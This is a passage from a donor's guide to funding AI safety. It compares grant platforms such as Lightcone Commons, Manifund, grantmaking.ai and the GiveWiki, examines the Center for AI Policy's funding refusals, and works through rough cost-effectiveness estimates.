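In July, Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others put in as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Both already supply much of the field's money through other channels. If these plans held, the two men also provided about three-fifths of this round, so the platform at first changed who gives the advice more than who provides the money.

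Zvi and Soares, who had both agreed to serve as evaluators on Lightcone Commons, were also recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. If a group did well in both places, the two results may reflect the same person's judgment.

Funders promise to send the money within two months of locking in their choices, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds. Recommendations are due around 23 October, so some groups may not receive their grants until late December. A donor who asks a group how much money it has should therefore also ask how much it expects to receive. A group that missed out may get another chance in the second round, with recommendations due around 23 January.

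By default, only the platform's funders, evaluators and direct grantors can read applications, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Evaluators can restrict their comments to an even smaller group. This probably makes them more willing to criticize, but it means small donors see a list of winners without the arguments behind it.

Donors can partly get around this in two ways. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round, so people who give to that fund may take part indirectly. Lightcone Commons imported applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, where much of the same material is public.

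### Manifund

Manifund's regrantors spend their budgets on the same site where anyone can donate, so a small donor can find a regrantor whose judgment seems good and give to a project that regrantor has funded. Unlike the S-process, Manifund has no formula for combining opinions, so donors have to read them and combine them themselves.

Austin Chen has pointed out that people are reluctant to criticize acquaintances in public. This applies to his own platform too, so a page full of friendly comments may mean that the doubters kept quiet. A well-known founder can attract donors and comments within days while an unknown founder with an equally good plan gets none, so donors can't infer anything about a plan from a lack of comments.

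Pages also go out of date once the fundraising ends. A project may have found money elsewhere or changed its plans since its last update. Before giving, a donor should check the date of the latest post and, if it is more than a month or two old, write to the applicant.

Manifund's *Trace*, a free database of AI safety grants, helps donors check a group's other income. It compiles grant records from public sources and lets people browse them by funder or recipient. A donor who finds an appealing project could check in five minutes whether a large funder has already paid for it. But the database doesn't include undisclosed funding, such as gifts from private individuals, so a group with no recorded grants isn't necessarily short of money.

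### grantmaking.ai

The website grantmaking.ai combines profiles of AI safety groups and researchers with reviews and comments from people who know the field. Its founders want a newcomer to be able to find a list of projects that several trusted people recommend and that still need money. The team has described it as a cross between Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GiveWell. It is closer to Crunchbase, because it mostly collects other people's opinions.

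*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) invited applications for a first round of $1 million, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor who started the project, supplied the money. The team set aside $100,000 of it as grant budgets for the people who wrote the best comments. The remaining $900,000 would cover 18 to 180 grants, depending on their size.

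Grants of this size might pay for a few months of a researcher's time or for computing power. Individuals could apply without setting up an organization.

Three people reviewed the applications: Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated more than $1.5 million. The site published a little about each reviewer, including that Leech was looking for critiques and for odd ideas that might turn out well. Donors who share a reviewer's tastes have some reason to start with that person's choices.

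The reviewers had only 15 days between the priority deadline of 13 July and the target date for decisions. This was deliberate, because large funders can take months and a small project may not survive the wait. A grant from this round is therefore weaker evidence than one that followed a long investigation. It is a sign that a competent person read the application and liked it.

The round's requirements make its outcome fairly easy to follow. Applications were mostly public, although applicants could keep sensitive details private. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* (2026) says that each recipient must also post a public progress update every quarter. If the decisions came on time, the first updates were due around the end of October. In December, a small donor can choose a few funded projects, compare each application with what the recipient has done since, ask about any missing updates, and offer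 more money to a project that is going well. This was never as easy with the Long-Term Future Fund.

It is harder to tell whether the round left good projects unfunded. During the application period, someone who answered a prospective applicant's question thought there was more money available than great applicants could use. If that was still true in July, a donor should be wary of projects the reviewers turned down. The team hoped to grant about $1 million a month if the first round went well, so a December donor should also check whether a newer round is already funding similar work.

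The database's team fills in profiles from public sources, then invites the people concerned to take them over and add details such as how long their savings will last. A profile that nobody has claimed may offer little more than outdated public information. Applicants had to report other funding only while the round was open, so this requirement kept their entries current for just a few weeks.

Rewarding good comments with a grant budget should attract people willing to do careful work, but it may also make them reluctant to annoy the judges. One reader worried that early comments and famous names would sway reviewers. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round.

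### The GiveWiki

The GiveWiki, an earlier attempt, ranked projects by where people had already given. Its organizers collected the records of 220 donors to 88 projects, nearly all of which worked at least partly on AI safety. Much of the data came from the public grant lists of large funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another 36 donors supplied their own records.

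The organizers then scored each donor's track record using later evaluations of projects. They gave each project a support score based on who had donated to it, giving more weight to donors with better records. This is sensible because someone who has repeatedly backed good projects early probably knows something useful, and the ranking let strangers benefit from that knowledge without meeting them. Small donors could read the results for free and look up the past gifts of donors who had agreed to be listed.

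The ranking mostly reflected professional grantmakers' decisions. FAR.AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center ranked highest, with scores of 212 or 213, and the organizers acknowledged that grants from funds had heavily influenced all three positions. For donors who wanted less conventional options, they pointed to three groups with scores of 209 that those funds had influenced less. One was the Center on Long-Term Risk, where seven donors other than Open Philanthropy and Tallinn accounted for about 61% of the influence on its score.

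Near the top of the list, 22 projects scored between 186 and 213, and the organizers thought the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. Ranking first was therefore almost no reason to choose a project over the others near it. A low score often meant only that the project's supporters had never entered their donations.

Old donations also counted towards the scores of groups that had since changed. Part of the Alignment Research Center's high score came from donations made before the team that tested AI models split off to become METR, so some of those donors may have cared mainly about work the Center no longer did.

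The GiveWiki's most serious gap was its lack of reliable information about which projects still needed money. Its method made this worse, because projects earned high scores by attracting donations, and those that had attracted the most often needed another gift least. More than 50 donors, with over $700,000 to give in total, had said they wanted to follow the recommendations, but each would still have had to write to a project to ask whether it needed money. The organizers told readers to confirm that a project was fundraising before they gave, and planned to require projects to enter their fundraising goals and keep them up to date.

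## Investigating a single organization

Ratings and recommendation lists can help a donor find a promising group, but they are often months old and rarely explain what another gift would pay for. To learn that, the donor has to study the group itself. For a gift of a few thousand dollars, this can mean a few hours of reading and one email with specific questions.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a good group to practise investigating. It lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published much more about its budget, results and rejected grant applications than most groups do.

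### What to read and what to ask

A donor should first write down the group's theory of change in their own words, as a chain of steps. CAIP's was roughly that its staff would meet the congressional aides who handle AI, and the aides would come to see its proposals as serious. An AI disaster or a mass movement would then push Congress to act. Congress would pass something close to CAIP's model law, which required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block their release. The audits would catch dangerous systems in time.

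Writing out the chain shows which steps the group controls. CAIP controlled little beyond the meetings, and Green-Lowe accepted that Congress might do nothing for years. A donor could still have supported the group, but only if they thought Congress would eventually act and that it would matter who had a bill ready. According to its page *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund also prefers applicants with a concrete picture of how their work reduces risk, though it will support some good projects with vaguer plans.

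The donor can then compare what the group promised with what it did. The best sources for past promises are launch posts, annual plans and old funding appeals. For example, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said in its 2023 launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, that it wanted regulation that would build the capacity to understand AI risks and to shut projects down. It did produce a proposal, publishing a model law in April 2024 and a revised version a year later.

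Its influence is harder to judge. By May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers, with an average of about six full-time staff. Those figures are evidence of hard work, but not that anyone in Congress changed course. The better evidence is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices because doing so would break Washington norms. A former staff member later wrote that the group didn't really know what impact it had had.

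Most US nonprofits, including lobbying groups, file a yearly Form 990 with the tax authorities, and anyone can read these forms online for free. The full version lists income, spending, assets and the pay of senior staff, so a donor can check whether the group spends its money on the work it describes. However, the smallest groups file only a short notice with almost no financial information, and a project housed inside another charity has no filing of its own. The latest figures are also often more than a year old, so the donor should ask for the current budget too.

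A donor can estimate how long a group can last by dividing its cash by its monthly spending. CAIP had about $150,000 and spent about $133,000 a month, so its cash would last roughly five weeks. A group with two years of spending in the bank can usually wait for another gift, while one with five weeks may close even if a small donor gives.

The most useful question about room for more funding is what the next $10,000 would buy. At CAIP, it would have paid for a little over two days of operations. More than 90% of the budget went on staff, and Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to cut it, because the group had only two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. A gift of $10,000 would therefore have achieved very little unless other people gave much more.

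One reader of his appeal was unwilling to donate alone but would have joined a pact in which nobody paid until pledges reached a set amount. CAIP's page on Manifund worked similarly, in that CAIP would receive nothing unless the page raised at least $50,000. But $50,000 covered only about 11 days of CAIP's spending, so donors could have met the target and still seen the group close the same month.

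Finally, the donor should ask which funders the group has approached, how those funders responded, and whether the donor may contact them. The invented answers below contrast answers a donor can check with answers almost any group could give.

| Question | Research group, good answer | Research group, weak answer | Advocacy group, good answer | Advocacy group, weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does your work reduce risk? | Our test finds hidden sabotage by AI models, and two companies have agreed to run it before each release | Our papers improve understanding of AI | We want one clause added to one bill, and this committee will decide | We raise awareness in government |
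| What did you promise last year, and what happened? | Two papers and a tool; we finished one paper and dropped the tool because it didn't work | A list of publications, with no earlier plan to compare | We wanted three sponsors and got one, whose office will confirm our part | The number of meetings we held |
| How long will your money last? | Seven months, or ten if a pending grant arrives | We always need support | Five months, and here is the budget | We will close next month unless you give |
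| What would the next $10,000 buy? | Computing time for one named experiment | General progress on our mission | Travel for 12 voters to meet their representatives | More advocacy |
| Who has turned you down? | One funder doubted our method, and here is our reply | Funders don't understand our field | Two can't pay for lobbying; a third doubted our access, and you may ask why | Funders are afraid of politics |

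A good answer to a donor's questions often includes a failure. A group that set a target and missed it has at least given the donor a way to measure its performance, and a director who can explain why the group missed probably understands the work. The donor can also read a research group's papers or show them to a specialist. An advocacy group's claims are harder to check without calling people who saw the work, because much of its best work happens in private.

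### How far one week gets an outsider

In 2025, someone at Manifund spent about 20 hours trying to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. The result, *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, is a good guide to what a careful outsider can learn from public information.

The author first had to narrow a field of more than 50 organizations. The usual division into technical and policy groups seemed unhelpful, so the author divided them by theory of change. "Guarding" groups try to make sure that companies build or release AI models only when it is safe, for example by testing models or campaigning for laws. "Robustness" groups try to make the models themselves safer. Another category covered groups that help others do this work. The author then focused on nonprofits doing robustness work that might still apply to superintelligent AI, partly because outsiders find that work especially hard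 to judge.

That left 13 groups. For each one, the author recorded whether it took donations online, was openly asking for them, had used Manifund, and had fewer than ten full-time staff. Only six were openly seeking donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex AI Safety, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien, and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. All but the Center for AI Safety had fewer than ten staff.

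The author was unsure how to rank these six and didn't try. Twenty hours across 13 groups is at most about an hour and a half each, since some of that time went to categories. The author expected to write something quite different after 100 hours or more.

The list still saves a donor time, because it rules out seven groups that weren't openly asking for money. But what an outsider finds depends heavily on where they look. Five of the six remaining groups had sought money on Manifund, and the author found two of them only because they had. A similar group that raised money privately could easily have been missed. The table also omits results, reserves and research quality, which a donor most needs to know to choose among the six. An outsider with a spare week would probably learn more by asking three of these groups the questions above than by adding another ten groups to the table.

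The author found that the only information about a project was often its own appeal and the fact that nobody else had funded it. The author suggested that Manifund invite groups to explain why they hadn't found money elsewhere, and let experts leave anonymous reactions such as "Right idea, wrong team". Such reactions would help donors tell whether an expert objects to the plan or to the team.

### What a large funder's absence means

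When a large funder hasn't supported a group, donors often worry about adverse selection, meaning that the opportunities left to small donors may be the ones that better-informed funders turned down. The worry is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the funder actually considered the group.

Suppose a donor thinks 30% of groups of a certain kind are good, and a large funder accepts 80% of the good groups it reviews and 20% of the poor ones. These numbers are invented. If the funder reviews 1,000 such groups, 300 good and 700 poor, it turns down 60 good groups and 560 poor ones. The chance that a rejected group is good is therefore 60 ÷ (60 + 560), or about 10%.

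Now suppose the funder has time to review only 40% of the groups, which it picks without regard to quality. It funds 96 of the 120 good groups it reviews and 56 of the 280 poor ones. That leaves 204 good groups and 644 poor ones without its money, so if a donor knows only that a particular group has no money from this funder, the chance that the group is good is about 24%.

| What the donor knows | Good groups | Poor groups | Chance that the group is good |
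|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the funder's view | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The funder reviewed the group and refused it | 60 | 560 | about 10% |
| The group is unfunded, and the funder reviews 40% of groups | 204 | 644 | about 24% |

The lack of a grant is therefore weak evidence against a group, unless a funder refused one after a proper review, in which case the evidence is strong. A donor can often find out which happened by asking the group whether it applied and how far the funder's investigation went.

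The example also shows how much a donor's own research can achieve. Suppose the donor investigates the group independently, is as accurate as the funder, and reaches a favourable verdict. If the funder refused the group after a review, the two verdicts cancel out and the chance returns to 30%. If the group was merely unfunded, the donor's verdict raises the chance from 24% to about 56%. Most part-time donors are less accurate than the funder, so they have better prospects with groups that large funders haven't examined than with groups those funders have examined and refused.

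The lack of a grant from a large funder can be weak evidence against an organization. Timaeus, one of the 13 groups on Manifund's list, received a start-up grant through Manifund several months before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported it. A donor who took the lack of a large funder as a warning would have avoided Timaeus when a small grant was most useful.

### Refusals that say little about quality

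A funder can refuse a good group for legal reasons. In the United States, CAIP and many other lobbying groups are 501(c)(4) organizations, nonprofits whose donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. Ordinary charities can give such groups only limited amounts, and many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't support them at all. The former CAIP staff member estimated that this makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to them. Even Manifund, which was willing to help CAIP, could initially promise only $50,000 from its limited budget for such groups.

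Some funders exclude whole subfields, often because of their backers' preferences or reputations. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Some groups also do better without a particular funder's money. For example, a policy group outside the United States may have more influence if its backers are local, and a group that criticizes AI companies may not want a funder with ties to one.

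Grantmakers don't have time to investigate every proposal fully. One who left Coefficient Giving in 2026 recalled regularly seeing proposals that might have deserved money but that his team rejected or left waiting for lack of time. He estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving employee writes that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The employee was recruiting and so had a reason to stress the shortage, but the two accounts agree.

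These reasons can change the calculation. If the funder in the example refuses half of all applicants for reasons unrelated to quality and judges the rest as before, a known refusal lowers the chance that a group is good from 30% to about 22%, rather than to 10%.

A donor shouldn't simply accept the innocent explanation, because rejected groups prefer it. The Open Philanthropy employee said his team recommended groups to other funders when it liked them but couldn't fund them through Good Ventures. So a group that was refused for a harmless reason may be able to point to a referral. If it can't, the donor should be more suspicious, but not certain, since funders don't have to explain themselves.

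### The refusals at the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe made his public appeal in May 2025, when CAIP had about 30 days left. He wrote that a year earlier, donors had given six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Since then, he had approached eight funders and individuals without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. He said none of them had offered a specific criticism of the group's work.

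The eight refusals were nothing like eight separate investigations. If all eight had investigated CAIP independently, each as accurately as the funder in the example, the chance that it was a good group would fall from 30% to roughly 1 in 150,000. But the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024 and later told Green-Lowe that one of its managers knew too little about CAIP to have a view. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group earlier, said they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. Someone at Manifund, one of the eight, replied to the appeal that the platform hadn't spoken with CAIP before.

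Open Philanthropy's refusal deserves more weight because it followed months of contact. Green-Lowe later published the email, in which staff praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and thought its lobbying record fell short of the especially high standard they set for 501(c)(4) groups. The criticisms were brief, but a donor who had read only the original appeal wouldn't have known about them. Donors may therefore benefit from asking a group to share its rejection letters instead of describing them.

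Readers drew different conclusions from the appeal. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would hesitate to give to a struggling group that so many funders had passed over, because funders usually know things they won't say in public. He also felt unable to judge from outside whether a lobbying group was offending people or crowding out better ones. He generally recommended such a gift only if the donor was confident it could do little harm, had a good idea of the funders' reasons and disagreed with them, thought little of the funders' judgment, or knew enough to judge independently. He doubted that fear of politics fully explained the funders' decisions, because cautious funders could have recommended CAIP to bolder ones.

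Michael Dickens, who had rated CAIP highly in his 2024 review of AI policy groups, wrote down his doubts, slept on the decision, and then donated $10,000. He guessed that funders were too wary of political work, but admitted that there might be a reason he couldn't see. Another commenter, who had worked with CAIP but had no financial stake in it, described its team as competent and well connected.

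When a reader later asked why major donors had passed on the group, Green-Lowe suggested that one factor might be that Thomas Larsen, who had co-founded CAIP and led it at its launch, left within a year. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to do research and writing instead. The former staff member wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Several people who knew the funding world had told this staff member that such problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. None of them thought the group had done more harm than good.

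These later accounts make the refusals look more reasonable than they did in May 2025. They also give donors a reason to ask any young group who has left and why, which the appeal did not say.

### The director's case against the funders

Green-Lowe blamed the way AI safety funders work, arguing that they favoured research because their staff's backgrounds led them to understand it better than advocacy. He used public profiles to classify grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, he got the equivalent of five experts. A similar calculation gave 19 academic-style researchers, or almost four for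 each advocate.

The ratio depends on his weights. If all five borderline cases count as full experts and none as researchers, it falls to about 2.2 to 1. The count also leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders and the outside experts whom funders consult. But researchers outnumber advocates with either set of weights, and Open Philanthropy hired a specialist in politics only in April 2025, shortly after refusing CAIP. A donor has some reason to trust these funders less on lobbying than on research. However, the count isn't enough to show that their backgrounds caused this refusal, and some funders did support other advocacy groups.

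Green-Lowe also criticized AI safety funders' methods. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each applicant on published criteria, such as whether a programme provided the apartments it had promised. He could find no comparable system among AI safety funders. The Long-Term Future Fund gave each application only an overall score from –5 to +5. Green-Lowe never learned how many meetings or changes to bills Open Philanthropy expected for $2 million, and said he might have turned the work down if he had known its expectations in 2023.

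One grantmaker replied that groups would optimize for whatever the criteria measured, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and override the total score when it seemed wrong. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said he doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, but that is too sweeping, since Green-Lowe had run competitions with formal criteria.

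The homelessness example supports his case less than it seems to, because a funder can count apartments as a final outcome, and AI safety has no final outcome to count. With published criteria, CAIP would still have known what its funders wanted, and other donors would have known what a refusal meant, but the criteria wouldn't have settled whether CAIP deserved the money.

Green-Lowe advised donors who distrust the large funders to hire an analyst for about three months, at a cost of around $50,000. He thought this could make sense for someone with as little as $100,000 to give, if the analyst's advice doubled the good each dollar did. But that donor would only break even, because half the money would pay for the analyst. Sharing the cost with other donors would make hiring an analyst more attractive.

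### What became of the group

CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff, according to its donation page. Restarting would take about $150,000 a month, with at least six months of funding ($900,000) secured. In August 2026, its home page still listed two activities: a network for young AI safety advocates and free, confidential reviews of draft laws.

The closure doesn't prove that the funders were right, because their refusals helped cause it. It also doesn't prove that Dickens's gift was a mistake, since he knew the group might close and thought the risk was worth taking. Another $10,000 wouldn't bring the lobbyists back unless others supplied the remaining $890,000, so a donor today would do better to ask what a gift would add to the two activities that survived.

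## Making a rough cost-effectiveness estimate

A donor who has investigated a lobbying group and a research programme may think well of both and still not know which to fund. A rough cost-effectiveness estimate lets the donor compare the two on the same scale. The estimate has to rest on guesses, but writing them down at least lets the donor see which guess the answer depends on most.

### How to build one

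The donor starts by choosing a unit. For work meant to prevent a catastrophe, some people use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent). The reduction is absolute, so lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 10,000 microdooms, and so is lowering it from 70% to 69%. To compare two groups that do similar work, a simpler unit such as the number of useful research projects may be enough, and it lets the donor avoid the hardest guesses.

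Next, the donor gives each step in the group's theory of change a probability or a size, estimating each probability as if the earlier steps had worked. The donor then multiplies the numbers, divides by the cost, and varies the inputs to see which changes would reverse the choice.

### A law and a year of research

Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, asked forum members why nobody did this regularly. Thomas Larsen, who co-founded the Center for AI Policy that year, replied with two worked examples.

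One of Larsen's estimates was for a campaign to pass a law regulating the training of the most advanced AI models. Based on how often bills pass and the political climate, he guessed that the law had a 4% chance of passing and that, if passed, it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.01 gives an expected reduction of 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

The other was a year of research by an average participant in MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers. About 100 people had worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for about ten years, or about 1,000 person-years. That seemed low to Larsen, so he arbitrarily raised it to 3,000. He supposed that all this work had solved 1% of the problem, and that solving the whole problem was half of what humanity needs to avoid catastrophe. One more year is then worth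 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms.

Larsen called both of these "terrible estimates". Most of the value of a trainee's year might come from making that person a better researcher later. The law might set up a licensing body that the industry soon controlled, which could raise the risk by five points instead of lowering it by one.

The 1% is the least reliable number in the research example, because nobody knows how large the alignment problem is. If the field has solved only 0.1% of it, a year of research is worth about 0.17 microdooms. If it has solved 5%, the figure is 8.3. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 5% are equally likely should use their average, about 2%, instead of the middle value. That doubles the estimate to 3.4 microdooms. Larsen said he would normally enter ranges instead of single numbers for this reason.

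The two results also aren't quite in the same unit. The law's figure is a direct reduction in the probability of catastrophe, while the research figure is a share of a complete solution. Since a complete solution can only remove the risk that exists, a donor who puts that risk at 20% would multiply the research estimate by 0.2, which gives about 0.3 microdooms.

### Adding the cost

Larsen gave no costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of research costs $100,000 and the campaign costs $4 million, roughly what the Center for AI Policy would have spent in two and a half years at $133,000 a month. The table shows microdooms per $1 million under different assumptions.

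| Assumptions | Campaign | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen's inputs | 100 | 17 |
| The field has solved 0.1% of the problem | 100 | 1.7 |
| The field has solved 5% of the problem | 100 | 83 |
| The risk of catastrophe is 20%, so research can remove at most that | 100 | 3.3 |
| The law had a 3% chance without the campaign | 25 | 17 |
| The law had a 3% chance without the campaign, and the field has solved 5% | 25 | 83 |
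| The law has a one-in-six chance of raising the risk by five points | 0 | 17 |

With Larsen's inputs, the campaign does six times as much good per dollar as the research, but two reasonable changes to those inputs would make the research three times as effective as the campaign. The biggest concern is how likely the law is to pass without the campaign. Larsen used the law's overall chance of passing, but the campaign's effect is only the amount by which it raises that chance. Before refining anything else, a donor could ask people who follow Congress whether a similar bill would go forward without the campaign.

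Research has a similar problem. Larsen divided all past progress by all past work, which gives the average progress per unit of work, but the next researcher may add less than earlier ones did.

### What happened when people tried it

Sempere began his 2021 evaluations hoping that even very wide estimates would be useful. If one organization produced between 1 and 1 million units of good from a given amount of money, and another between 0.01 and 1,000, a donor should choose the first even though the ranges overlap. He ended up with only partial answers for each organization, and noted how confident he was in them.

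Sempere's most instructive case was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food if, for example, a nuclear war blocked out the sun. The group had published a model in which it was about 95% confident that extra money for its work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere replaced several inputs he disagreed with and got about 50%, which he still thought was a good result for the group.

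Sempere estimated the value of LessWrong, a site where people discuss AI safety research, by counting votes. He treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time, so the 40,000 votes of 2020 came to about 17 researcher-years, from a site with about six staff. The total depends heavily on that exchange rate. At one week per 100 votes, it would be about 8 researcher-years, not far above the number of staff. Sempere also didn't know how many of the posts would have appeared elsewhere without LessWrong.

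He also counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in his earlier review of 24 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, and significant errors in his assessments of at least three of ten prize-winning forum posts. A donor making a first estimate is unlikely to do better, so it helps to have someone else check the arithmetic.

Other people have estimated the value of a whole career in AI safety. In one simple model, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, the risk falls by 10 percentage points, and everyone contributes equally. Each new person is worth about 10 microdooms. In a second model, the existing 350 people already lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average person is worth 286 microdooms and the median person 31. The average is even higher than the figure for someone who outperforms 90% of the field, so a donor who uses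 it to judge an ordinary researcher will expect far too much.

Larsen's research example implies that all the field's work by 2023 was worth half a percentage point. In the second career model, the field is worth 10 points, so the estimates differ by a factor of 20 before anyone evaluates a particular person or project.

### Comparing YouTube channels

Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose a much narrower question, partly because anyone can look up how many people watched a video. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. They multiply views by the length of the video and the share that people watch, then by three weights:

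- The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or ability to help.
- The fidelity weight compares how well a minute of the video gets an important message across with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
- The message weight runs from –1 to 1, depending on how far the donor agrees with the message.

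They then divide by cost, including a fair wage for unpaid work and subtracting advertising income. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and promoting a video through YouTube advertisements would buy about 8.

Creators soon challenged the data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, wrote that the comparison undercounted viewing time for his short clips by a factor of about ten and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch stood by the higher cost because Trazzi had worked for weeks without pay. Miles thought the comparison had overstated his funding about threefold and left out his videos on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. He calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness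 by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the cost figure was meant to include income Miles gave up. Both creators had an interest in a higher score, but they also had the viewing records.

The weights were as much of a problem as the data. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone named Miles first, so he gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Trazzi replied that Miles was simply the earliest AI safety YouTuber. The combined weight for Trazzi's own YouTube channel was one-sixtieth of Miles's, although its second most-watched video was an interview with Miles.

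Jeff Kaufman, a forum member who works in biosecurity, doubted that a video's value grows in proportion to its length. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch wasn't sure he agreed, and thought longer videos were more likely to make people act. When Michael Dickens recalculated the list using views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, Trazzi's short clips came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. When he combined views and minutes, they came fifth. The finding that short clips are poor value therefore depends largely on the choice of unit.

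The most basic objection came from a commenter called lilly, who compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out. A donor wants to know how many cases of malaria the nets prevent. Trazzi reported that a video by Siliconversations asking viewers to email their representatives had led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Those emails may change nothing, but they are a better measure than viewer-minutes because they are closer to the outcome a donor wants.

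This comparison is still the most useful of these attempts because the groups are similar and outsiders could correct it within days. A donor can use it to choose between video channels, preferably with corrected data and their own weights, though Abramovitch didn't think it should cause large shifts in funding.

### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Dickens also wanted to adjust for how many videos each channel had made. AI in Context, which belongs to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had scored well because of one very successful video. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, agreed that people should expect later videos to do less well.

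When a donor picks the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate is likely to be too high. As an invented example, suppose ten groups are each worth 20 microdooms per $1 million, and each estimate is independently as likely to be 10 too high as 10 too low. Every estimate is unbiased, but the chance that at least one comes out at 30 is more than 99.9%. A donor who gives to the group with the highest estimate will almost certainly expect 30 and get 20.

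In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky explained how to correct for this. His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. A beer-rating site he cites applies the same reasoning by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that method, the new restaurant would score about 4.0 and the old one about 4.7.

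For charities, the donor needs a prior, which is a belief about how good such groups usually are before looking at the estimate. The adjusted figure lies between the prior and the estimate:

adjusted figure = prior + *w* × (estimate – prior)

*w* = (spread of the prior)² ÷ [(spread of the prior)² + (typical error of the estimate)²]

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics of adjusting an estimate toward a prior for GiveWell. If the prior is 0 with a spread of 1, and the estimate is 10 with a typical error of 1, the adjusted figure is 5. If the typical error is 10, the adjusted figure is only about 0.1, so the donor should nearly ignore the estimate.

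A microdoom corresponds to about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, so at 100 microdooms per $1 million, Larsen's campaign would save a life for about $1.25. GiveWell's estimates for malaria medicine start at about $2,000 per life saved. A figure so far from anything else a donor has seen in charity is more likely to contain a large error than to be right.

Estimates made by multiplying guesses tend to be wrong by factors, so it makes sense to apply the formula on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a donor believes AI safety groups typically achieve 10 microdooms per $1 million, give or take a factor of three, and that both of Larsen's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The donor should then move only about 19% of the way from the prior to each estimate on that scale. The campaign falls from 100 to about 15 and the research from 17 to about 11, which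 reduces the campaign's lead from sixfold to about 40%. If the campaign's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 and the research estimate by only three, research is slightly ahead, at 13 to 12.

Donors sometimes try to be cautious by cutting every estimate by 90%. GiveWell opposed this because the size of the cut should depend on how weak the estimate is and how far it is from the prior. Cutting every estimate equally also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help a donor choose between two groups.

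The prior is itself a guess. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took a programme estimated to save a life for $100 and assumed it was among the best 5%. He calculated that an average charity would then cost $4,500 per life saved if charities varied widely, and $260 if they varied little. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should shrink estimates, but argued that the bell-shaped prior in the formula doesn't suit every case. If a few AI safety groups are hundreds of times better than the rest, the formula will shrink their estimates too far. Karnofsky doubted that people could usually do the calculation formally. He put more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of reasoning, and a donor can do the same by estimating a group's value in a second way before trusting the first estimate.

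### Whether donors should use the numbers

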